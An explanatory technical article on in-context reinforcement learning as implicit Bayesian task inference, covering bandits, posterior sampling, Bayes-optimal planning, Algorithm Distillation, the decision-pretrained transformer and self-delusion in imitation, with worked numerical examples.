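# In-context decision-making as implicit Bayesian inference over tasks

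## Learning a new task from context: the basic ideas

A trained model does in-context reinforcement learning when it gets better at earning reward in a new task while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a numerical reward, the weights keep being adjusted for as long as the learning goes on. In the in-context kind, only the model's input changes, growing by one entry each time the model acts and the result comes back.

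The usual small example is a row of slot machines. In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network (one that carries an internal state from step to step) on randomly generated problems with five levers. Each lever had its own fixed chance of paying out, between 0 and 1. On new problems of 100 pulls each, the trained network won 78.7 times on average, while pulling levers at random won 49.9 times. A player who knew the best lever from the start would win about 83 times. Nothing distinguishes the levers on the first pull, so no player can expect better than an even chance of winning it. To average 78.7 wins, the network therefore has to play much better on its fiftieth pull than on its first, even though its weights stay the same.

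One explanation of how a model learns a new task from context is that it infers which task it faces and acts on that inference, much as a statistician would who knew how the tasks had been generated. We need some vocabulary to state this explanation exactly and distinguish it from its main rival.

### Tasks, contexts and regret

A task is one decision problem with its own fixed rules and rewards. Five levers with different payout chances, for example, would be a different task. The model isn't told which task it is in and has only the context, also called the history, which is the record of past observations, actions and rewards that it reads before it acts. Rewards matter most in the slot-machine case. In a similar experiment with two levers, described in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) found that the network's play fell to chance level when they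 removed the reward from its input.

Statisticians call slot-machine problems multi-armed bandits and call the levers arms. Pulling an arm yields a reward but doesn't change the situation. In a Markov decision process, by contrast, the agent is always in some state, and its action affects both the reward and the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Duan and colleagues' second kind of test used randomly generated Markov decision processes with ten states and five actions, which the agent played for 10 to 100 rounds of ten steps each. To play well, the agent has to use early rounds to learn where the actions lead and what rewards they give, and later rounds to collect the reward.

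A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. An ordinary policy depends only on the current state. An in-context learner's policy depends on both the state and the context, so its behaviour can change even though the rule stays the same.

Regret measures how much reward such a policy loses by not taking the best action from the start. If the best arm has mean reward μ* and the arm pulled at step t has mean reward μ(t), the regret after T pulls is the sum of μ* − μ(t) over all T steps. For the five-armed network above, the regret is four or five wins over a hundred pulls.

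### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a bag holds nine fair coins and one biased coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Someone draws a coin, tosses it four times and gets four heads. Is it the biased coin?

Before any toss, the probability that the coin is loaded is 0.1, which is called the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the observed tosses under each hypothesis. Four heads in a row have probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.316, if the coin is loaded and 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, if it is fair. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they sum to one. The products are 0.0316 and 0.0563, so the posterior probability that the coin is loaded is 0.36. This is well above the prior, but the coin is still more likely to be fair. After ten heads in a row, the posterior would be about 0.86.

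For decision tasks the rule has the same form:

P(task | context) ∝ P(task) × P(context | task)

Two features of the coin example carry over to inferring a task from context. First, the order of the tosses does not matter, so the counts of heads and tails contain all the information the tosses give about which coin it is. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Second, a coin that was never in the bag has a prior probability of zero, and no sequence of tosses can make its probability higher.

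### Two ways of acting on a posterior

The posterior alone does not determine the best action, because actions also produce information. Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, handles this by drawing one task at random from the posterior at each step and taking the action that would be best if that task were the true one. It therefore chooses each action with the probability that the action is best under the posterior. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms. The first has given a reward in 600 of 1,000 pulls, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in two of five. A greedy agent, which always takes the arm with the highest estimate, would stay with the first arm. Posterior sampling chooses the first arm with probability 0.82 and the second practically never. It chooses the third with probability 0.18, because that arm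 might still turn out to be better.

The Bayes-optimal agent maximizes expected total reward under the prior, counting the value of what each action reveals, and does so without choosing at random. Duff and Barto illustrate this in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* with two coins of unknown bias and twenty flips to divide between them to get as many heads as possible. Early on, flipping the coin that looks worse can be the better choice, because if it turns out to be good, the agent can use it for many later flips. On the last flip, information has no further use, so the Bayes-optimal agent takes whichever coin looks better, while a posterior sampler might still try the other. When later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the optimal policy eventually settles on a single arm, and with some probability that arm is not the best one. Michael Rothschild showed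 this in 1974, and Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025) discuss it in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*.

Both agents usually require too much computation to run exactly. With coins and simple priors, updating the posterior means adding one to a count, but Duan and colleagues describe the exact update as intractable in all but the simplest cases. A posterior sampler must also solve each task it draws, and the Bayes-optimal agent must plan for everything it might learn. Choosing between two coins for twenty flips can produce 4²⁰ sequences of choices and outcomes, more than a trillion. Because only the counts matter, these reduce to 1,771 distinct final records, and a computer can easily work backwards from them. Bandits with independent arms and discounted rewards have a further shortcut, the Gittins index, which scores each arm separately so that the agent need only pull the arm with the highest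 score. General Markov decision processes have no such shortcut. Duff and Barto explain that the number of combinations of state and information a planner must examine grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. This is why the textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents Thompson sampling as a common approximation to a fully Bayesian method that is impractical to compute.

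### The account and its rival

The Bayesian account of in-context reinforcement learning holds that training can produce a network that behaves like one of these agents without anyone programming the calculation. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the posterior-sampling version for models trained to predict a task's optimal action from a context. Given the context, the network implicitly forms a posterior over tasks, samples a task from that posterior, and follows the optimal policy for the sampled task. As the context grows, the posterior concentrates on the true task and performance improves. On this account, the network already has suitable behaviour for each task and improves by identifying which one it faces. The prior comes from the training data, so tasks that were common in training start out more probable.

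The rival account is that the network runs a general learning algorithm in its activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this as the usual hypothesis about why such models can handle new tasks. One candidate is temporal-difference learning, which keeps an estimate of the future reward from each state and moves it a little towards the sum of the reward just received and the estimate for the next state. This procedure contains no list of possible tasks, so it would work, at some speed, on tasks unlike any in the training data.

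The two accounts overlap. Bayesian updating is itself a way of learning, and the 2016 papers used the vocabulary of both. Wang and colleagues described a second reinforcement learning procedure inside the network, separate from the one that trained it, but they also said it depends on the prior. Duan and colleagues called what their network learns a "fast" algorithm, and explained its behaviour by the agent's belief about which Markov decision process it is in. The accounts differ mainly on whether the computation is tied to the range of tasks seen in training or would also work outside it.

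### A weak claim and a strong one

"The model infers the task" can mean two things. The weak claim concerns behaviour only: the model acts as if it had inferred the task. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, give it an exact form for posterior samplers. There must be some prior over tasks, and some fixed rule K(a | task) for acting in each task, such that after any context the model's probability of taking action a is

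π(a | context) = Σ K(a | task) × P(task | context)

with the sum running over all tasks (an integral, if they form a continuum). In Thompson sampling, K puts all its weight on the task's best action. The definition does not require the network to hold a posterior anywhere inside it. Nor does it cover the Bayes-optimal agent, whose choice depends on the value of information under the whole posterior and so does not split into contributions from single tasks. For that agent the weak claim has to be a separate one, that the model acts as the optimal plan would.

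Good performance is not enough to establish even the weak claim. Chen and colleagues trained one model whose regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling in a bandit with normally distributed rewards, but whose action probabilities violated conditions that every posterior sampler must meet. Similar regret is easy to observe, but by itself it is little evidence of how the model chooses its actions.

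The strong claim is that the network's internal states track the posterior, or a sufficient statistic from which the posterior follows. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, call this the structural claim. They note that in the simplest case, a bandit whose arms either win or lose, it is enough to remember the number of wins and losses for each arm. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, illustrate the claim with a coin. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the ideal probability of heads after t tosses is (heads + 1)/(t + 2). A predictor therefore needs one memory state for each pair of counts, and heads-then-tails should lead to the same state as tails-then-heads. When they trained a small recurrent network to predict such tosses and plotted its memory in two dimensions, the states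 formed a grid much like the ideal one.

A model could satisfy the weak claim without the strong one. For example, a huge table listing the right action probabilities for every possible context would behave perfectly without tracking anything, so behavioural tests alone cannot establish the strong claim. The weak claim is enough to predict what a model will do on familiar tasks, but the strong one matters when we want to know what the model computes once the tasks change.

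### Where the ideas came from

William R. Thompson proposed posterior sampling in 1933 for clinical trials, where doctors want to give patients the better of two treatments while still finding out which one it is. His method then went mostly unused for decades. Herbert Robbins formulated the bandit problem in its definitive form in 1952, and he and Tze Leung Lai introduced regret as the measure of performance on it in 1985. According to Qu and colleagues, several studies around 2010 revived Thompson's method by showing how well it performed in practice.

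The idea of a Bayes-optimal agent has separate origins in control theory. In 1959, Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba showed how to compute such an agent in principle by treating its information as part of the state. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, kept the full formulation but sought to reduce the computation it requires by using simulation and trainable approximations instead of exact planning.

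The recurrent agents of 2016 dropped the explicit Bayesian model. Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues each trained a network to collect reward across many sampled tasks. On two-armed bandits, Wang and colleagues' network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and somewhat higher regret than the Gittins strategy. On Duan and colleagues' hardest bandit, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network won 438.9 times against 463.7 for an approximate Gittins strategy. The same architecture closed that gap when they trained it to copy the Gittins player, so it could represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not produced it.

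### Rewards outside the training tasks

The two accounts often predict the same behaviour on tasks like those in training, but their predictions can differ when the model meets rewards that no training task contained. Moeini and colleagues suggest that the early agents generalised narrowly because they matched each new task to the nearest training tasks and acted accordingly. They describe why some later models generalise further as an open problem. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes a related weakness in Bayes-optimal agents, which act in new situations "as if the uncertainty were known".

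Wang and colleagues trained a model on two-armed bandits whose payout probabilities always summed to one, so a loss on one arm was as strong evidence for the other arm as a win on that other arm. Suppose a model trained only on such bandits is then tested on one whose arms pay out 30 and 10 percent of the time. If it keeps applying its training prior, it treats each loss on one arm as evidence for the other. It therefore keeps switching between them, and in the long run about a third of its pulls go to the worse arm. An algorithm that kept a separate average for each arm, and explored enough to estimate both, would settle on the better one.

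## Which Bayesian agent a training method produces

Training can produce Bayesian behaviour because, when the context doesn't identify the task, a network performs best on average over the training tasks by weighing all the tasks that fit the context. The training target determines how the network uses this weighing, and can produce a posterior sampler, a Bayes-optimal agent or a copy of some other learner. Judging a given model therefore has to start with how its developers trained it.

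### Why minimising log-loss leads to a posterior

The derivation is simplest for a network that only predicts, which is where Ortega and colleagues begin in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. In each round of training, a program draws a task from the prior, the task generates a sequence x, and the network incurs a penalty of −log π(x), where π(x) is the probability it gave to that sequence. This penalty, the log-loss, is zero for a sequence that the network predicted with certainty and grows without limit as the predicted probability approaches zero. Its expected value is

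E[loss] = Σ P(task) Σ P(x | task) × (−log π(x))

with the outer sum over tasks and the inner one over sequences. The task affects which sequence comes up, but the penalty itself depends only on the sequence. The sum over tasks can therefore come first, which leaves

E[loss] = −Σ P(x) log π(x), where P(x) = Σ P(task) × P(x | task)

This quantity is the cross-entropy between P and π. It equals the entropy of P, which the network can't change, plus a divergence that is never negative and is zero only when π = P. The best possible network therefore gives each sequence x the probability P(x), which is the average of its probabilities under all the tasks, weighted by the prior.

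An average over tasks sounds static, but a network that predicts with it adapts to its context. Dividing the probability of the context plus one more symbol by the probability of the context alone gives

π(next | context) = Σ P(task | context) × P(next | task, context)

which statisticians call the posterior predictive. Each task makes its own prediction, and the posterior supplies the weights.

The bag with nine fair coins and one biased coin shows how this happens without anyone calculating a posterior. Suppose the training data hold 100,000 sequences of tosses, each from a coin drawn at random from the full bag. About 10,000 sequences come from the biased coin, and 3,164 of those begin with four heads. The other 90,000 come from fair coins, and 5,625 of those begin with four heads. Among these 8,789 sequences, the fifth toss is heads about 59% of the time. The network minimises its loss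 after four heads by matching that frequency, which is the posterior predictive, 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.5. The weights 0.36 and 0.64 are the posterior probabilities of a biased and a fair coin, and they are also the proportions in which the two kinds of coin appear among the 8,789 sequences.

The same argument limits the extra loss when the true task is improbable. The mixture P(x) gives every sequence at least P(task) times the probability that the true task gives it. The ideal network's total loss therefore exceeds that of a predictor that knew the task from the start by at most −log P(task), however long the sequence gets. For the biased coin, this bound is about 2.3, using natural logarithms. For a task with a prior probability of zero, it is infinite.

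### When a trained network comes close to the ideal

All of this describes the network that minimises the expected loss. A trained network will resemble it only if the architecture can represent the posterior predictive, training finds weights that do so, and there are enough sampled tasks and sequences for the average loss to approximate the expected loss. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the minimiser. Whether it does depends on the optimiser, the network's memory and how many contexts the network has to treat differently. Coin tosses are easy because only the number of heads matters, not their order, so the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses reduce to 11 cases. Without such symmetries, the number of distinct cases grows exponentially with sequence length. The result is also not guaranteed to hold for sequences longer than those in training.

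For networks that choose actions, Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, turned these conditions into a bound. Suppose training uses n histories of T steps each, with rewards between −1 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected total reward of the trained model differs from that of the ideal agent for its training target by at most a constant times

T² × √R × ( √(log(N × T/δ) / n) + √ε )

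N measures the size of the model class, and ε measures how far the best model in that class falls short of the ideal. The bound has no term for failed optimisation because the theorem assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss on the data.

The factor R compares the actions that the ideal agent would take with those in the training histories, and equals 1 when the two have the same distribution. If the histories contain random pulls of five arms and the ideal agent always has one definite choice, R is 5^T after T pulls, or nearly ten million after ten. Real models may do far better than an upper bound suggests, but a large R reflects a real weakness, because a deployed model creates its own contexts and these may be rare in its training data.

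Whether a transformer can represent the Bayesian agent is a smaller worry, at least in simple problems. Lin and colleagues proved that a transformer can closely approximate Thompson sampling in a bandit whose rewards depend linearly on a few unknown parameters with a normal prior. The number of layers in their construction grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps.

### From predicting observations to choosing actions

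The derivation carries over when the network predicts an action label instead of the next observation. Suppose that some expert supplies the labels and may use information that the network lacks, such as the identity of the task. Lin and colleagues show that the ideal network then reproduces the expert's action probabilities averaged over everything it can't observe:

π(a | context, state) = E[ expert's probability of a | context, state ]

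What the expert knows and the network doesn't therefore determines which agent comes out.

| Training target | Information hidden from the network | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| The best action in the task | Which task it is | Posterior sampler |
| The next action of a learning algorithm, with its full history as context | None | Copy of that algorithm |
| The next action of a learning algorithm, with only part of its history as context | The task and the missing history | Average of the algorithm's possible actions, weighted by the posterior |
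| Highest total reward across tasks (no labels) | Which task it is | Bayes-optimal agent |

With optimal-action labels, the expert puts all its probability on the task's best action. Averaging over the posterior then gives each action the probability that it is the best one, and choosing actions with these probabilities is Thompson sampling. While the model is uncertain which arm is best, it spreads its predictions over several arms, so sampling from them produces exploration even though nothing in training rewards it. If the expert is imperfect and picks the best arm only 60% of the time, the ideal model does the same, even after it has identified the task with certainty.

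When a network is trained to maximize total reward, there are no labels to average. Its actions can depend only on its context, and the Bayes-optimal agent is by definition the one that achieves the highest expected reward across the training tasks under that constraint. Reaching this optimum is difficult because nobody has that agent's actions to copy. In Ortega and colleagues' recipe, the network estimates the total future reward of each action and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(β × estimate). Training starts with β at zero, which makes the choices random, and raises it until they are nearly deterministic, while temporal-difference learning updates the estimates. The estimates come to include the value of information because later actions can use what the present one reveals.

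This is a much harder optimisation problem than fitting labels, and training can fall short in practice, as it did for Duan and colleagues' network on the 50-armed bandit. Copying the Gittins player closed the gap because that player uses only the history, which the network also has, so by the averaging argument the ideal imitator is an exact copy. Supervised training can therefore also produce a nearly Bayes-optimal agent, as long as someone can supply the actions of one.

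### Imitating a learner: Algorithm Distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate a learning algorithm at work. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks and saved everything it did, from its first clumsy attempts to its final competent play. The transformer then learned to predict each action from the history before it, with the loss

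−Σ log π(a_t | history up to t, current observation)

summed over all steps and all tasks. The source algorithm gets better as its history grows, so a network that predicts its actions accurately has to get better too.

One of the environments, Dark Room, is a 9 × 9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent sees only its own position, gets a reward at the goal, and has 20 steps per episode. The trained transformer improved from episode to episode in new runs with its weights fixed. It needed a context spanning two to four episodes to learn nearly optimally, because a shorter context may not contain the reward that shows where the goal is. A transformer trained in the same way on expert play alone failed to explore in most of the environments.

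If the transformer's input included everything the source algorithm used, ideal training would reproduce that algorithm. The transformer would need no inference about the task beyond what the source does, and a poor source would yield a poor copy, however many histories the training data contained. In practice, the input contained much less. Laskin and colleagues trained the transformer on stretches of history that started at random points. In Dark Room, the source also ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel, all improving one shared network, but the training data kept each copy's history separate. The actions in one history therefore reflected discoveries made in the other 99. A model given only that history has to average over the posterior on the tasks and discoveries that could explain it.

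The hidden information also helps explain why the transformer needed fewer steps in the environment than its source. A single copy's history shows fast improvement because the other copies' experience contributed to it. Laskin and colleagues got a similar gain from a source with only one agent by keeping every tenth episode, so that each recorded episode was ten episodes of learning ahead of the one before.

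Algorithm Distillation does not generally produce a posterior sampler as Chen and colleagues define it, because their definition requires a fixed rule for acting in each task. The source algorithm acts differently early and late in the same task, and the distilled model learns to do the same. The model could therefore fail tests for posterior sampling even if it matches its training target exactly.

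### The decision-pretrained transformer

The decision-pretrained transformer, or DPT, uses the first target in the table. To make one training example, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, drew a task and gathered a context D in it, consisting of n records of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. They then drew a separate query state and labelled it with the task's optimal action there, a*. The transformer predicts this label from every initial portion D_j of the context, and its loss is

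−Σ log M(a* | query state, D_j)

where M is the transformer's predicted distribution and the sum runs over the portions. With no records at all, the best prediction is the prior probability that each action is optimal.

For bandits, Lee and colleagues used 100,000 examples with five arms, whose mean rewards were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and contexts of up to 500 pulls. A program chose the pulls without regard to reward, picking random frequencies for the arms and often adding extra pulls of one randomly chosen arm. Since the order of the pulls carries no information about the task, they shuffled the pulls and gave the transformer no information about position.

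Online, the trained model starts with an empty context, samples actions from its predicted distribution, and adds the results to the context after each pull in a bandit or each episode in a longer task. Offline, it receives a finished context and takes the action with the highest predicted probability. Only the online version is a posterior sampler. The offline version picks the action most likely to be best. This may not be the action with the highest expected reward, because the labels don't record how much better the best action is. Suppose action A is better by 0.1 with probability 0.6, and action B is better by 1 with probability 0.4. The offline model takes A, although B's expected reward is 0.34 higher.

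Lee and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that the online model and a posterior sampler whose prior is the training distribution produce every sequence of states and actions with the same probability, given the same earlier data and the same task. For a bandit, the proof takes one step. Among training examples with context D, the probability that the label is action a equals the posterior probability that a is best. If M matches this probability, sampling from M is the same as drawing a task from the posterior and taking that task's best action.

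The theorem assumes consistency, meaning that M equals the true conditional distribution of the labels for every context and query state. To support this assumption, Lee and colleagues cite a result that the squared error, averaged over training contexts, shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. But the average error can be small even if errors are large on contexts that are rare in training, and an online model may well encounter such contexts. The theorem thus identifies the agent that DPT approaches under ideal training, but testing is needed to determine how close a particular model has come.

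#### Who gathered the context

A further condition concerns the actions in the training contexts. Written out in full, the posterior that the model learns is

P(task | D) ∝ P(task) × Π P(r, s′ | task, s, a) × P(a | task, s, earlier records)

where the product runs over the records, r is the reward and s′ the next state. The last factor is the probability that whoever gathered the data would take action a in that task. A posterior sampler leaves this factor out. Lee and colleagues call a data source compliant if its actions depend only on what it has observed so far and not on private knowledge of the task. The last factor is then the same for every task and cancels.

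It follows directly that two compliant data sources that can produce the same contexts lead to the same ideal model (their Proposition 6.4), even if one pulls arms at random and the other runs a good bandit algorithm. The choice of source still affects how many examples training needs, through the factor R in Lin and colleagues' bound.

Data from an expert who knows the best arm violate the condition. Lee and colleagues trained a second model on contexts with extra pulls of the best arm. In such data, being pulled often is itself evidence that an arm is good. The model learned this and, when given fixed datasets, behaved like a cautious algorithm that avoids rarely tried arms.

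#### Better than the algorithm behind the data

DPT can outperform the algorithm that gathered its data because it uses the contexts as evidence and takes its labels from the tasks themselves. Lee and colleagues prove a case of this for linear bandits, where each action has d known numerical features and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown and differ from task to task. The contexts come from a version of Thompson sampling that treats the actions as unrelated.

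Over K pulls, the regret of the ideal DPT grows at most as d√K, where d is the number of features, ignoring constants and logarithms. The corresponding bound for the algorithm that generated its training data is √(number of arms × K). With two features and 1,000 arms, the factors in front of √K are 2 and about 32. With the ten arms used in the experiment, they are 2 and about 3. The gain comes from the prior, which reflects the linear structure shared by all the training tasks. Pulling one arm therefore also updates the posterior for the others, even though the model was not given the features. The proof compares only upper bounds, not the regrets themselves, but DPT did clearly outperform that algorithm in the experiment.

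The theorem also extends known results for posterior sampling to the ideal model in other problems. For Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the ideal model's regret over K episodes grows at most as H^1.5 × S × √(A × K), when the test tasks come from the training distribution.

#### Tasks with several steps

For tasks with more than one step, Theorem 1 covers a modified training scheme, not the one Lee and colleagues used in their experiments. A posterior sampler draws one task at the start of an episode and follows that task's optimal policy to the end. The original DPT samples afresh at every step. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, ten steps from either end, and doesn't know which end holds the goal. A posterior sampler picks an end and reaches it in ten steps, while a model that chooses left or right anew at each step needs 100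 steps on average to reach an end.

The modified scheme adds a list of other states to the model's input, each with the optimal action for the same task. During deployment, this list holds the model's own earlier moves in the current episode. Once the model has stepped left, only the task with the goal on the left fits the list, so the model keeps going left. In a bandit, each episode is a single pull and the list is always empty, so the original scheme is exact. For longer tasks, Lee and colleagues call the original scheme a convenient approximation.

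#### Where the labels come from

DPT's main practical limitation is that it needs optimal actions, which developers often don't know. In Dark Room, Lee and colleagues instead used the actions of agents trained on each task by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the model did about as well. Lin and colleagues consider labels estimated from a complete history of the task. Their guarantee requires these labels to be distributed like draws from the posterior given that history. A single best guess meets this requirement only when the history leaves little doubt about which action is best.

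*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* varies both the context and the training labels. One model is still trained on optimal-action labels, but its context contains pairwise preferences instead of rewards. The averaging argument still applies to that model, with a posterior based on preferences. Other models in the paper learn without optimal-action labels, so the DPT theorem gives no guarantee for them.

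### Why an agent's own actions are not evidence

The condition on who gathered the context reflects a problem for any model that learns by imitation and then acts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one, and a model learns to predict the expert's choices and their results. When the context shows the expert opening box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there.

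Now the model chooses a box itself. It assigns each box a probability of one half and happens to pick box 1. If it updates on this choice as if the expert had made it, its probability that the prize is in box 1 rises to one. Picking box 2 would have raised the probability for box 2 to one in the same way. The correct probability is still one half, because the prize's location caused the expert's choice but had no influence on the model's. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion.

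The remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions. Observations count as evidence about the task, whereas an action that the agent chose itself only determines which observation comes next. In the notation of causal inference, do(a) marks an action set in this way. A Thompson sampler, as the 2019 paper by Ortega and colleagues defines it, chooses its next action with probability

P(next action = a) = Σ P(a | task, past) × P(task | do(past actions), past observations)

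and after each new observation o_t it updates the posterior by

P(task | do(a_1 … a_t), o_1 … o_t) ∝ P(o_t | task, past, a_t) × P(task | do(a_1 … a_t−1), o_1 … o_t−1)

Ordinary conditioning would multiply the right-hand side of the second formula by P(a_t | task, past), the probability that the expert would have taken that action. The same factor cancels when DPT's data source is compliant.

A five-armed bandit from *Shaking the foundations* shows how badly this factor can distort the model's beliefs. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if arm 3 is not the best, so the probability that it is should fall from 1/5 to 1/13. But if the model treats its own pull as the expert's, it also counts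 the pull as evidence. The expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best, so the probability rises to 1/3 instead. After ten such losses in a row, the model would be 99.6% sure that arm 3 is the best.

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, with 20 pulls per run. With ordinary conditioning, one run pulled arm 3 nineteen times, won five times and never tried the best arm. Another run settled on a different wrong arm, and only the third found the best arm. With interventions, all three runs tried several arms and ended mostly on the best arm. Three runs of each version only illustrate the difference, but the calculation shows that it is expected.

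More data of the same kind will not solve the problem. Recordings of the expert in the two-box game contain no frogs, so a model can't learn from them what to conclude from finding one. In general, when the model's action departs from a recording, the recording can't show what would have happened next, and another recording that does contain the action may come from a different task. Ortega and colleagues described learning an adaptive policy from demonstrations alone as an open problem. Douglas (2024) discusses the same failure and a related one, which involves a model's implicit prediction of the policy behind the actions it is generating.

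The delusion does little harm when the observations reveal the task quickly, because little uncertainty is left for the actions to distort. Otherwise, it can be avoided by changing how the training data are generated. During training, the agent can choose the actions while an expert who knows the task labels each step with the action the expert would have taken. The loss uses only the expert's labels, and the only actions in the context are the agent's own, so the network never learns to treat those actions as hints from someone who knows the task. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching. DPT gets the same effect from fixed data by taking the contexts from a compliant source and the labels from the optimal policy. Training for total reward also avoids the problem, because the agent produces all its training contexts itself.

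In DPT's modified scheme, the model does use its list of moves as evidence, but only about the task it has sampled for the current episode, not the task it is really in. When the episode ends, its records join the context, where only the results of the actions count as evidence.

Models trained on expert play have no such protection. Laskin and colleagues attribute the failure of their expert-trained transformer to data that showed no learning, but self-delusion could also have contributed. An expert in Dark Room walks straight to the goal, so a model that treats its own first steps as an expert's would take them as evidence of where the goal is. Algorithm Distillation avoids this problem when the context holds the source algorithm's complete history, because the source's actions then depend only on information that is also in the model's context. Shortening the context brings back some of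 the risk, because direct movement in the data may reflect a reward that the source found before the context begins, while the same movement by the model may be due to chance.

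## A worked example: two possible tasks and two actions

A problem with two tasks and two actions is small enough to solve by hand, yet it shows how differently a posterior sampler and a Bayes-optimal agent can behave. Each action gives a reward of 1 or 0. Action A gives 1 with probability 0.6 in both tasks. Action B gives 1 with probability 0.9 in task G and 0.2 in task N. The prior probability of G is 0.3. The agent knows all these numbers but not which task it faces. If it knew the task, it would take B in G and A in N.

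### What each result reveals

If the agent tries B and B pays, the prior times the likelihood is:

- G: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
- N: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

The products sum to 0.41, the probability that B succeeds on the first try. If it does, the posterior on G is 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. If B fails, the products are 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the posterior on G falls to 0.03/0.59, or about 0.05.

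A success with A gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the posterior is 0.18/0.60 = 0.3, the same as the prior. A failure also leaves it at 0.3. A has the same success probability in both tasks, so the agent can learn which task it faces only by taking B.

When the posterior probability of G is p, B gives a reward with probability 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.7p. This is higher than A's 0.6 only if p is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

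### Sampling, greed and planning

A posterior sampler draws G with probability 0.3 and then takes B. Otherwise it draws N and takes A. Taking A gives no information about the task, so the probability of taking B on the next step is still 0.3. The chance that the sampler hasn't taken B after ten steps is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

A greedy agent compares B's expected reward of 0.41 with A's 0.6 and takes A. A's results don't change the posterior, so the agent makes the same comparison at every step and never tries B. This is the right choice in task N, but in task G the agent earns 0.3 less reward per step on average than it would by taking B.

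*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives a general condition for this kind of failure. It calls an alternative task a decoy if that task's best action is not the best in the true task but has the same expected reward in both. Here N is a decoy for G, because A is best in N and has an expected reward of 0.6 in both tasks. The paper studies a greedy agent that has no prior, tries each action once, and then takes the best action for whichever task best fits its data. If the true task has a decoy, this agent has some chance of getting stuck on the decoy's best action forever. If there is no decoy, its regret grows only logarithmically. Changing A's expected reward in N from 0.6 to 0.5 would remove the decoy, since the agent could then gradually identify the task from A's results.

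The Bayes-optimal agent's first choice depends on how many steps it has. With two steps, taking A throughout yields 1.2. If the agent tries B first, it should continue with B after a success, when B's expected reward is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.66 = 0.66, and switch to A after a failure, when B's is only 0.24. The expected total is

0.41 + 0.41 × 0.66 + 0.59 × 0.6 = 1.04

so A is the better first choice. One remaining step is too few to make up for the 0.19 that trying B costs at the start.

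With ten steps, a simple plan is to try B once, then take B for all remaining steps if it succeeds and A if it fails. Each of the nine later steps is worth 0.41 × 0.66 + 0.59 × 0.6, or 0.625, so the total is 0.41 + 9 × 0.625 = 6.04. This narrowly beats the 6.0 from always taking A. The plan needs at least nine steps in total to do better than always taking A.

The Bayes-optimal agent does better because it can still change its mind after the first success. To find its plan, let V(k, p) be the highest expected total with k steps left and a posterior of p on G, and let b = 0.2 + 0.7p be the chance that B pays. Since A teaches nothing, an agent that prefers A now will prefer it for the rest of the task. Therefore

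V(k, p) = max{ 0.6k, b + b × V(k − 1, p after a success) + (1 − b) × V(k − 1, p after a failure) }

with V(0, p) = 0. Working backwards from the last step gives 6.38 for ten steps. The optimal plan starts with B and keeps taking it as long as its successes outnumber its failures. The only exceptions come in the last three steps, when four successes against three failures, or five against four, no longer justify continuing. With this freedom to switch back, trying B first already pays off with five steps.

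The same kind of backward calculation gives the posterior sampler's expected total:

| Agent | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.20 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Posterior sampler | 1.10 | 2.90 | 6.09 |
| Bayes-optimal | 1.20 | 3.03 | 6.38 |
| Told the task in advance | 1.38 | 3.45 | 6.90 |

The sampler earns less reward than the greedy agent over eight or fewer steps and more over nine or more. It gives up reward to explore whether or not enough steps remain to use what it learns, because the posterior doesn't depend on the number of steps left.

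### Which Bayesian?

All three agents use the same prior and the same posterior, so "acts like a Bayesian" describes each of them. Their choices still differ, as they do here in a ten-step task:

| Results of B so far | Posterior on G | Chance that B pays | Posterior sampler | Greedy | Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.41 | B with probability 0.30 | A | B |
| One failure | 0.05 | 0.24 | B with probability 0.05 | A | A |
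| One success | 0.66 | 0.66 | B with probability 0.66 | B | B |
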